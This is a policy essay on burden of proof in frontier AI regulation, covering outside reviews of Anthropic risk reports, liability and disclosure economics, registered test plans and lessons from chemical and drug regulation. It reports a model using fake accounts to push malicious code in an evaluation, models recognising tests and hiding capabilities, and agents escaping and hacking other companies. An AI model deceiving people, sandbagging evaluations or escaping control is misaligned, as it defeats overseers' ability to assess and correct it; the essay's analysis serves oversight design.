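In one run of the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the evaluation. The cause matters because improved training would make the models safer in real use, while recognising the evaluation might improve only their test results. Repeating the same test would not show which explanation is correct.

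### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. The part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger covert abilities, and recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

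METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its evidence. In October 2025 it agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor them (METR, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It objected that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the evidence about its aims, and that Anthropic had very limited evidence for an upper bound on the model's abilities.

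The review of another Anthropic report, on the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate research, was harsher. Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative, so it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been consistent with a 49% chance. Five employees first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them, but one never directly said that the model fell short.

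METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, because METR had its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. The evidence from public use could not have existed before release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, so a regulator limited to that evidence might have blocked a model that METR considered safe enough.

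METR remained uncertain even with better access to Anthropic's internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw extensive internal data for the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

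Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company could also have vetoed several of the earlier reviews, although it let METR publish its criticisms. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own internal report. A regulator would need the right to see the evidence and to publish its conclusions. These reviews cover only one developer, and others may have better or worse evidence.

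### A ban, a lower standard, staged release or no duty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, are the best defenders of a ban. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) pointed to the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. The limits of testing support a ban on systems that could take over the first time they fail, because people can count failures only if they survive them, and such a system might well recognise a test. But these limits are a poor reason to ban a model that fails even easy versions of every dangerous task.

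Lee and colleagues offer the best defence of a lower standard. They would let a developer combine tests, expert judgement and comparisons with existing systems, since many of the systems that AI replaces never passed a formal safety assessment either. A government office could reasonably approve software for assessing bids if it made no more serious errors than the staff who did the work before. This approach suits harms that people can detect and correct, but it is less well suited to catastrophes. The survey of 16 employees shows how easily expert judgement can seem to rule out more than it does, and comparing a new model with those already on sale can miss a danger that grows with each release.

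Clymer and colleagues provide the strongest case for staged release, though they do not use the term. They would approve a system for a limited period, have auditors monitor it, and revoke the approval if new evidence undermined the safety case. The developer could use what it learned at each stage to justify the next. For example, 300 vetted engineers each making 100 requests a day would make three million requests in 100 days. If the requests were independent and none failed, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a million. Because the engineers would not be attacking the system, their record would be evidence about accidents, not misuse. The developer would still need skilled testers to attack the system before each expansion.

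Staging also has to start inside the company. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model's release to selected partners on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that internal models often have access to training systems and security controls while outsiders know little about them. It proposes requiring a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A regulator that reviewed only public releases would have missed the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

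Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that tests of a model alone can show whether it is safe, give the best defense of leaving the burden of proof on challengers. The burden is also easier for challengers to meet, because they need only one successful demonstration to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, while a developer has to rule out every method of eliciting it. But a model that hides an ability from its developer can also hide it from challengers, who usually have less access. Challengers would therefore be most likely to fail with the models that are hardest to test.

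Of the four, staged release with the burden on the developer fits the evidence best, because the developer has to prove only a limited claim at each stage, and each stage produces better evidence for the next claim. It does not work for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Before publishing weights, a developer should have to show that the model would be safe even without safeguards. If the developer cannot show this, the regulator should refuse publication, even if it lets the developer keep offering the model under supervision.

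## How the burden of proof changes the incentive to test

Releasing a model in stages produces better evidence only if the developer looks for problems at each stage. Running a test may cost less than a bad result, which can delay the release, require the developer to add expensive safeguards and give a future claimant evidence to use in court. A developer that never runs the test avoids these consequences, unless the law penalizes it for not finding out.

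### Why ignorance can pay

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses when liability gives a company a reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. In the model, a company does not know whether an accident would do a lot of damage or a little, but can find out before deciding how much to spend on precautions. Shavell assumes that the company cares only about its average costs and has no insurance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) describes and extends the model.

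Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains as much as society does from learning about the risk and investigates whenever that is worthwhile. Under negligence, the result depends on what courts expect the company to know. If a court judges precautions only against what the company actually knew, the company can gain by not investigating.

Suppose a developer that knows nothing about its model must spend 10 on safeguards to count as careful. If it investigates, there is a 90% chance it learns the model is harmless and needs to spend only 2, and a 10% chance it learns the model is dangerous and must spend 100. It would spend 11.8 on average after investigating, so it is better off not knowing, even if finding out costs nothing.

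Other versions of negligence law encourage companies to investigate rather than stay ignorant. If courts treat a failure to investigate as negligence in itself, a company that does not investigate must pay for any harm, however careful it was otherwise. The incentive to investigate can even be too strong, because a company that learns what care is required and takes it is not liable for the harm that still occurs.

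When companies can buy insurance, even strict liability may fail to make them investigate their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that companies dislike risk and can insure at a fair price. A company that investigates might learn that it belongs in the expensive group, while one that stays ignorant can insure at the average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a different insurance policy could solve this problem by charging every company the same premium and giving a rebate to those that discover a serious risk and take the extra care it requires.

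Laws that punish only knowing conduct also give companies a reason not to monitor their systems. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and the best evidence for that is an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring tool. If OpenAI had no such tool, the plaintiffs would have less evidence.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found the same problem in lawsuits over chemicals. No toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. A person who developed cancer decades after exposure had to prove that a particular product caused it, and usually only the manufacturer could afford the research. Manufacturers were generally safe from such claims if they did no research. Extensive research might produce the claimant's best evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably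 protect the manufacturer in court.

Wagner's argument assumes that companies weigh these costs rationally and that neither victims nor the government will do the research instead. The argument applies to delayed harms with many possible causes. Wagner accepts that it may not hold when an injury appears immediately, or is rare and points to a single substance. It therefore fits attacks made with a chatbot's help better than intrusions by an AI agent, which are easier to trace.

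Regulation can discourage testing too. Wagner (2004) criticises laws that do not require companies to assess the harm they may cause but impose more regulation on those that do. An AI law that required safeguards only after a developer had found a dangerous capability would discourage testing in the same way. If the safeguards applied until the developer had ruled the capability out, the developer would have a reason to test for it.

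### One model under five rules

An invented example shows how much the burden-of-proof rule can matter. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer 100, a perfect test costs 5, and 10% of models are dangerous. A developer that finds its model dangerous withholds it and earns nothing. A developer that tests therefore earns 85 on average, which is 90% of 100, minus 5 for the test.

| Rule for an untested model | Average profit without testing | Does the developer test? |
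|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | No |
| The victim must prove a defect, so a dangerous model brings a 3% chance of paying 1,000 | 97 | No |
| The law presumes a defect, so a dangerous model brings a 30% chance of paying 1,000 | 70 | Yes |
| The same presumption, but the developer can pay only 400 | 88 | No |
| Release is barred | 0 | Yes |

Testing costs the developer 15 on average, 5 for the test and 10 for the chance of having to withhold the model. Liability makes the developer test only if the expected payments for releasing an untested model exceed 15. With damages of 1,000, a developer that releases a dangerous model must face more than a 15% chance of having to pay. The presumption raises the chance above this level by making claims easier to win, but it fails when the developer can't afford the damages, which is most likely after a catastrophe.

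The bar does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, but it can require tests that cost more than they are worth. If the test cost 50, a developer facing the bar would still run it and earn 40, while under the presumption it would release the model untested and earn 70. Releasing it untested would also be better for society if the developer's revenue matched the public benefit and its expected payments matched the expected harm. The bar is easier to defend for harms that no company could pay for.

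### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Developers who have to publish their test results may choose to test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that do not know how risky their products are but can pay to find out. Customers know only the average risk, and a company can choose to prove its test result to them. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that companies are not liable for harm.

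Suppose half of the products are low-risk and half are high-risk. A company earns 12 if customers know its product is low-risk, 2 if they know it is high-risk, and 6 if they know nobody has tested it. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests earns 7 on average, so the test is worth 1 to it.

Under voluntary disclosure, a company with a bad result keeps quiet. Customers grow suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested. Suppose a silent company earns 5. A company that tests earns 12 after a good result and 5 after a bad one that it hides. If the two results are equally likely, it earns 8.5 on average, so the test is worth 3.5. A company facing a test that costs 2 will run it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result.

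Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure of test results can be better for society. Customers learn about bad results when disclosure is compulsory, but firms run more tests when it is voluntary, so customers hear about more good results. In the basic model, the choice makes no difference under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation and so do not care how risky the product is.

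This argument for secrecy is weaker when applied to AI. In the model, the people at risk are the customers, and a company tests in the hope of reassuring them. But a business that buys a coding model may not pay more for proof that it is useless for attacking water systems. In that case, letting developers keep bad results secret would lead to little extra testing, and water utilities would not learn about those results. The argument still applies to optional tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests, so a developer might skip a test that it expected to go badly.

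Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. That is a reason to combine a duty to disclose with a duty to test.

### Weak tests and second attempts

The test in the example was perfect, and real tests are not. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer may try five times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

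1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67.

If a developer can retry a test and needs only one pass, a test that catches four dangerous models in five on a single attempt will miss about two in three over five attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the developer reran identical questions on the same model. Changing the prompts or the scoring each time would bring them closer to independence.

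Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, works out how strict a test must be when the applicant already knows that its product is bad. The theory is about drug approval. According to Tetenov (2013), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, it assumes that applicants profit from approval even if the product does harm, know things about its quality that the regulator doesn't, and must pay for the trial in advance. A developer with a dangerous model will then attempt the test only if

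chance of a false pass × profit from approval > cost of the test.

The regulator can deter such developers by keeping the false-pass rate below the cost of the test divided by the profit from approval. In the example, that limit is 5/100, or 5%. At a false-pass rate of 20%, a developer would need five attempts on average, costing 25, to obtain an approval worth 100. At 4%, it would need 25 attempts on average, costing 125, so it would not start. For an average late-stage drug trial, which is very expensive, Tetenov calculates a limit of about 15%.

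For AI, this result means that the less a test costs relative to the profits at stake, the harder it must be to pass by luck. If an evaluation costs $5 million and a release earns $5 billion, the chance of passing by luck can be at most 0.1%. The evidence on how often capability tests miss dangers is limited, and it gives little reason to think they can meet that standard. Repeated attempts make the standard even harder to meet if a second attempt costs almost nothing once the developer has built the test.

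Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a related conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, which covers research that tests several claims at once. They conclude that the less extra claims add to the cost of the research, the more regulators should tighten the standard for each claim. No correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims. They do not study repeats of one test, but cheap repeats raise the same concern about extra chances to pass.

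Liability can partly substitute for a strict test. A developer that faces a 30% chance of paying 1,000 loses 200 on average by releasing a model it knows to be dangerous, so it would gain nothing from a lucky pass. If passing the test also gave the developer immunity from lawsuits, the regulator would again need a false-pass rate below 5%. A legislature should therefore be slow to grant immunity for passing a weak test.

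Tetenov's rule deters only developers that know their models are dangerous. A developer that does not know its model is dangerous will still take the test, so the test has to detect the danger.

Repeated testing is less of a problem if the regulator sees every result, but it still matters who decides when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research, result by result, to persuade a regulator to approve its product. If the company controls when research stops, it has a reason to stop as soon as the regulator is willing to approve. A regulator that can commit to a higher standard gets more research, but if the standard is too high, the company gives up.

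In the example, if safe models always pass the weak test, one pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.2%, and a second, independent pass lowers it to about 0.4%. If the regulator would accept anything below 3%, a developer that controls the research stops after one test. If the regulator has committed to a 1% limit, the developer pays 5 more for a second test. Meeting a standard that took 25 tests would cost more than the release could earn, so even a developer with a safe model would not try. Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the company control is best for society when research is sufficiently costly. Many AI evaluations are cheap relative to the profits from release, which favours letting the regulator decide when there is enough evidence.

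### A duty to test, and a penalty for missing tests

The simplest remedy is to require tests by law, but the law covers only what the regulator thought of. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resisted an open flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke was toxic. An AI rule might require developers to test whether a model can break into a simulated water network but not whether it can persuade an engineer to hand over a password.

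Courts can also hold a missing test against a manufacturer after someone has been hurt. Wagner's 1997 article proposes rules for three levels of testing. If a manufacturer has not done minimal safety tests, a claimant who shows exposure to the product and a serious harm that it might have caused gets a presumption of causation, which the manufacturer must rebut. If the manufacturer has done only the minimal tests, the claimant has to prove causation as usual. A manufacturer that has done comprehensive tests and found its product safe gets immunity. Ideally, a scientific panel would define the minimal tests, and companies would have five to ten years to comply.

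The proposal separates gaps in knowledge that a company could have filled from those that nobody could. For example, proving that a chemical causes cancer at a very low rate could take an experiment on six million rodents, and Wagner would not treat that as a minimal test. Likewise, an AI developer should not lose a case merely for failing to run millions of trials, but it could reasonably lose for skipping a standard test that took a week.

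American courts have sometimes reached a similar result without a formal rule. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri chemical plant had failed to monitor and record its toxic releases, so its neighbours could not show what they had been exposed to. The court ruled for them anyway, because the company's own conduct had made proof impossible. The German duty to secure findings rests on much the same idea. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unexamined.

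If a developer never ran a test, the developer has no result to hide. The best reason for a court to draw an adverse inference anyway is to give other developers an incentive to run the test. That works only if those developers know in advance which tests are required.

Wagner's plan also gives a manufacturer little reason to continue testing after a bad first result. By then it has done the minimum, the burden of proving causation is back on the claimant, and more research might supply that proof. A legislature could avoid this by requiring further tests after a bad result.

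California's employment rules are more flexible. Since October 2025, when someone claims that an employer's automated system discriminated, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, has been relevant to the claim and to any defence. The decision-maker can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer that finds and corrects a bias is therefore better placed than one that never tested, and one that finds a bias and ignores it may be worst placed. The drawback is uncertainty, because the rules do not specify how much weight to give a particular test.

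Negligence law may already penalise missing tests more than Wagner's account suggests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the tug lacked a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could similarly find a developer careless for skipping an inexpensive test that its competitors also skip. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That is plausible for developers that expect their records to look good, but those that most need to test may expect their records to look bad.

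### Protection for honest findings

Testing has little legal benefit for a developer if a bad result can be used against it and a good result gives it no protection. Several bills have therefore offered developers something in return for testing, but it is hard to reward testing without also rewarding convenient results.

California's SB 1047 originally offered such protection. In May 2024, *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) examined a version that let a developer claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might develop, certain hazardous capabilities. These included the ability to give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. A developer that reached this conclusion reasonably and in good faith,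 but was wrong, would not have violated the law.

Weil objected that this put too much weight on whether the developer's conclusion was reasonable. Nobody knew how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a state lawyer would struggle to prove that a failed precaution had been inadequate when no one had yet thought of a better one. Weil wanted developers to be strictly liable for harms arising from these systems' unpredictability, and to be required to carry insurance. Weil also wanted courts to impose punitive damages for smaller harms that showed a catastrophe had been likely, because some disasters would exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

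Unlike a good-faith exemption, strict liability gives a developer a reason to keep investigating after it has met the official standard. But that incentive depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the model and whether courts can estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. The legislature replaced the exemption with a duty of reasonable care before it passed the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

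Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a company met the law's specific requirements, including documentation for developers and impact assessments for companies using AI, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the state's Attorney General had to show otherwise. This encouraged testing because it rewarded a company for doing the paperwork whether or not the results were reassuring. But a company could do the paperwork thoroughly and still have a biased system. Colorado postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, due to start in January 2027, drops both the duty of care and the presumption.

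Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Such a defence would be most dangerous where the test is weakest, because it would remove the liability that otherwise deters a developer from relying on a lucky pass. Under the enacted law, hiring a verifier is voluntary.

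A safer form of protection could exempt a developer from fines for a danger it found, reported promptly and acted on, and bar courts from treating its decision to test as an admission of guilt. The developer would still have to compensate anyone its model injured. It would lose less if testing revealed a danger, and it would not benefit from a test designed to find no problems.

### Registered plans and independent evaluators

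A registered test plan can stop a developer from repeating a test until the model passes and then reporting only the pass. Before testing, the developer files a description of the model version, the tests, the number of attempts and the result that counts as a pass. Afterwards it reports everything, including abandoned runs, so the regulator can see if a model passed once and failed four times. American law already requires companies to register most clinical trials of drugs.

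Registration would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug trial is difficult to conduct in secret because it needs patients and hospitals, but an AI developer can run an evaluation privately and register it only once the model passes. It can also train the model on similar questions to raise the score without changing the underlying ability. The regulator could require developers to log every evaluation run and could keep some of the questions secret. Testers should still be able to investigate unexpected results after registering a plan, and they could report the extra tests separately so that readers can tell which results were predicted.

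Independent evaluators reduce the developer's control over which tests to run and when to stop. They need access, the right to publish, and the freedom to report unfavourable results without losing their next contract. To protect that freedom, a public agency should assign them, as Anthropic's framework suggests, or pay them from a fee on all developers. Otherwise, a developer could repeat the test by switching evaluators. If it hired five firms in turn, each with a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, and published only the most favourable report, it would again have a 67% chance of getting that model through.

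## What happened to testing when the burden was moved

Economic models predict that companies will test more when a missing result counts against them. Governments have tried such rules on chemicals and medicines long enough for auditors and researchers to count the tests. Most of these counts lack a proper comparison group, so they show what companies did under a rule but not always whether the rule caused it.

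### Chemicals when the agency had to act first

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to justify every test it ordered. Fourteen years after the law passed, the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, according to *Toxic Substances* (1990), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported that the EPA had by then required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when it began its reviews in 1979. That is about 0.3%, though many of the 62,000 probably did not need a full set of tests.

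Companies that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA but did not have to test it first. Only about 15% of their notices contained health or safety test data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and GAO concluded that companies had no incentive to run them. The EPA instead predicted toxicity from similar molecules. In Europe, companies sent authorities test results with their notices. The EPA and the European Union compared the EPA's predictions with those results in 1993 and found that their accuracy varied from one property to another.

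These figures fit Wagner's account of companies that choose ignorance, but a voluntary programme fits it less well. In 1998 the EPA joined with industry and environmental groups to collect basic data, and companies began supplying it for about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts, at least 14 times as many as the agency had covered with compulsory tests. Companies may have joined to avoid bad publicity or stricter rules. But they had not agreed to provide tests for 300 of the chemicals on the original list, and GAO was unsure whether the data would be enough to assess the risks.

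Compulsory testing was also slow. GAO's 2013 follow-up, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, found that the EPA had required tests of 34 chemicals since 2009. The EPA could take three to five years to complete a testing rule, and companies then needed two to two and a half years to do the tests. If an AI regulator waited that long for a result, the model would usually have few users left by the time it arrived.

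Congress strengthened the law in 2016 so that missing evidence about a new chemical counts against its manufacturer. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had since missed most of its deadlines for reviewing new and existing chemicals, partly because of gaps in its workforce planning. An AI regulator with too few staff could also fall behind.

### Chemicals when companies had to file first

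The EU's REACH regulation brought in far more data. According to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*, companies filed nearly 90,000 registrations during the ten years they had to register existing chemicals. The registrations covered far fewer than 90,000 chemicals, because several companies can register the same one.

*REACH Compliance*, a screening published by the German environment ministry (BMUV), evaluated 1,814 dossiers on chemicals that companies make or import in very large amounts, and found 58% deficient. Most of the deficient dossiers lacked sufficient information on only one or two points. Common faults included testing a material that did not match the registered substance and not following the appropriate guidelines. Later results from the project were less severe. EVISA (2018) reported that 32% of the 1,814 dossiers broke the rules, 31% complied and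 the rest needed more investigation.

The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) examined chemicals registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, counting individual data entries instead of whole dossiers. Averaged across types of information, 24% of entries broke the rules and 31% complied. The assessors could not decide whether many of the rest complied.

The European Chemicals Agency found higher failure rates in its own checks. In 2016 it carried out 183 checks and made 168 requests for missing data, a rate of about 91% according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2023 it made 301 checks and sent companies 251 decisions requiring more data, as JD Supra reported. But that year the agency focused on dossiers that might have gaps, so the 2023 result does not represent registrations in general.

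The agency originally had to check only 5% of dossiers. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum to 20%. In June 2026 the agency was still reporting problems with data quality and late updates, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

REACH supports the prediction that companies will produce evidence if they cannot sell without it, but it also suggests that many will submit weak evidence when a check is unlikely. Checking evidence should be easier for frontier AI, because only a few companies release these models and a regulator could examine every file. But AI testing could have a problem similar to REACH's mismatched test materials, since a developer could test an early version of a model and release a later one, or test it without the tools that customers will connect to it.

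California's Proposition 65 gave businesses a different reason to want evidence, because a business that omits a warning must be able to prove that its customers' exposure to a listed chemical is insignificant. The state has published exposure levels for about 300 of the roughly 900 listed chemicals, and a business that stays below the level does not have to give a warning. Supporters say that in its first years the law produced these levels much faster than federal agencies had. If so, that is better evidence of faster decisions than of extra testing, because state scientists could derive many of the levels from existing studies. AI developers that had to prove a risk insignificant might similarly press the government to define "insignificant".

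### Medicines for children, with a reward and a duty

Companies test most drugs on adults, and doctors then prescribe many of them to children. American law rewards companies for doing paediatric studies and also requires some of these studies. A company that completes studies requested by the FDA can receive six more months without competition from generic copies, whatever the studies find.

From 2002 to 2005, companies accepted 173 of the FDA's 214 requests (81%) for studies of drugs still under patent, according to GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007). They had finished 59 of these by the end of 2005. About 87% of the drugs that earned the reward had their labels changed, often because the studies had revealed ineffective treatment, wrong doses or unknown side effects in children. Nobody did the research for the 41 requests that companies refused. The FDA referred nine of these to a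 foundation, which had not funded any.

Companies mostly behaved as the economic models predict. They generally declined to study drugs whose patents had expired, because they had little to gain. GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011) found that no company had accepted a request to study such a drug since Congress renewed the programme in 2007.

The reward can also be the wrong size, because it depends on a drug's sales rather than on what the studies cost or how much children need them. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, an article written from the industry's perspective, cites a 2007 analysis that found the programme overpaid for best-selling drugs, while companies could lose money on others. A similar reward for AI safety tests, such as a longer period of market protection, would be worth most to the developers with the largest sales.

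The duty dates from 2003 and covers certain new drugs and new uses of existing ones. Between September 2007 and June 2010, companies completed studies of at least 80 products under the duty and 50 under the reward. Over the same period, the FDA granted 237 waivers and 131 deferrals among the 449 applications it had finished reviewing under the duty. GAO criticised the FDA because it could not say what was in about 381 other applications.

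A deferral lets a company sell a drug first and study it in children later. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 required studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% by the end of 2024. More than half of the studies received a later deadline. Companies should have completed 92% of the required studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but they had completed about 60%.

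Unfavorable findings also took longer to reach doctors. On average, it took 5.7 years to add an approval for children to a drug's label and 8.3 years to add a finding that the drug lacked safety or benefit in them. Companies may hurry studies that they expect to increase sales, as theory would suggest, but disappointing trials may also prompt further research that delays the label change. McGonigle and colleagues could not establish why studies ran late because too little information was public.

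European companies have been slow too. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that by November 2017 they had finished 38% of 326 paediatric trials required under EU law, although some of the others may not have been due yet.

It is hard to tell whether the duty or the reward works better. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* covers 768 products whose labels gained paediatric information between 2002 and 2019. It attributes 63% of the changes to the duty, 21% to the reward and 16% to both, and argues that the duty had the stronger influence. But the duty applies automatically to many applications, while the reward requires an FDA request, so the duty could account for more changes without being more effective for any one drug. FDA officials also told GAO that studies done for the reward were generally more extensive.

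The delays may be shorter for AI. McGonigle and colleagues found that the required studies were planned to take 5.6 years on average, whereas developers can run many capability tests in weeks. But the FDA has few ways to punish a company for a late study once a drug is on sale, and an AI developer might replace a model before its test results were due.

### Heart trials before and after registration

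Registering a test plan should make it harder for researchers to choose a favourable measure after seeing the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

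Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and their comparison cannot separate registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more directly involved in its trials. A trial can also be registered before publication but after it has begun. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 12 of the 25 later trials started before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the register.

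The 8% success rate after 2000 is also less surprising for trials of this size. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials, of which only 33 (about 28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. That is well above 8%, but it suggests that large trials often fail for reasons unrelated to registration.

Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period have found smaller effects or none. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, collected 322 trials, of which 70% were registered, but only a third of those in advance. Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits. Their odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, were about 19% lower, though the 95% confidence interval just included no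 difference (a ratio of 0.81, interval 0.65 to 1.02). *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, found no clear difference, with 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones reporting a significant main result.

An AI evaluation that clears a model is the equivalent of a trial that finds a benefit. The heart trials give some reason to expect that fewer evaluations would clear a model if developers had to set the passing score in advance, but not a reliable estimate of how many fewer. The late registrations are more directly relevant to AI. Medical researchers often registered trials after starting them, even though leading journals required registration in advance, and AI developers would find late registration even easier.

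### Whether companies pay for what they know

Lawyers sometimes warn companies that studying a danger will hurt them in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 jury-eligible people. They read versions of a car accident case that differed in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk. In some versions, the company had compared costs and benefits and decided against a safety improvement.

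Viscusi reports that the company's analysis made participants more likely to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. The more cautious finding is that even a sound analysis did not make these awards less likely. The awards were also larger when the company had placed a higher value on a human life, because participants used that value as a starting point. A company that gave safety more weight in its calculations could therefore pay more in damages.

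Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* reports later experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the company presented its analysis. Judges may be less likely to make such mistakes. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges assessed damages and risks more accurately than the jury-eligible participants did.

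MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the results unsurprising and recalled the public anger at Ford for rejecting an $11 safety alteration to its Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Jurors who punish such a decision may understand the analysis but object to the trade-off. The experiments also relied on a survey, and someone who reads a short description may react differently from a juror who has sat through a trial. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accused related mock-jury research of error and overreaching.

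The company in Viscusi's experiments knew about a danger and chose not to spend money on reducing it, so the experiments do not show that jurors punish testing itself. A comparable AI developer would discover that its model can attack water systems, then release it without a stricter filter because the filter would annoy customers. A developer that fixed the problem would be in a better position. But a developer cannot know before testing whether it can afford to fix what it finds, and that uncertainty could still discourage some tests.

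Environmental regulators have tried to reduce this penalty for knowing. Since 1995 the EPA has lowered fines for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Some states have gone further by granting immunity or letting companies keep their internal audits secret. In 2008 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had immunity or had recently faced enforcement.

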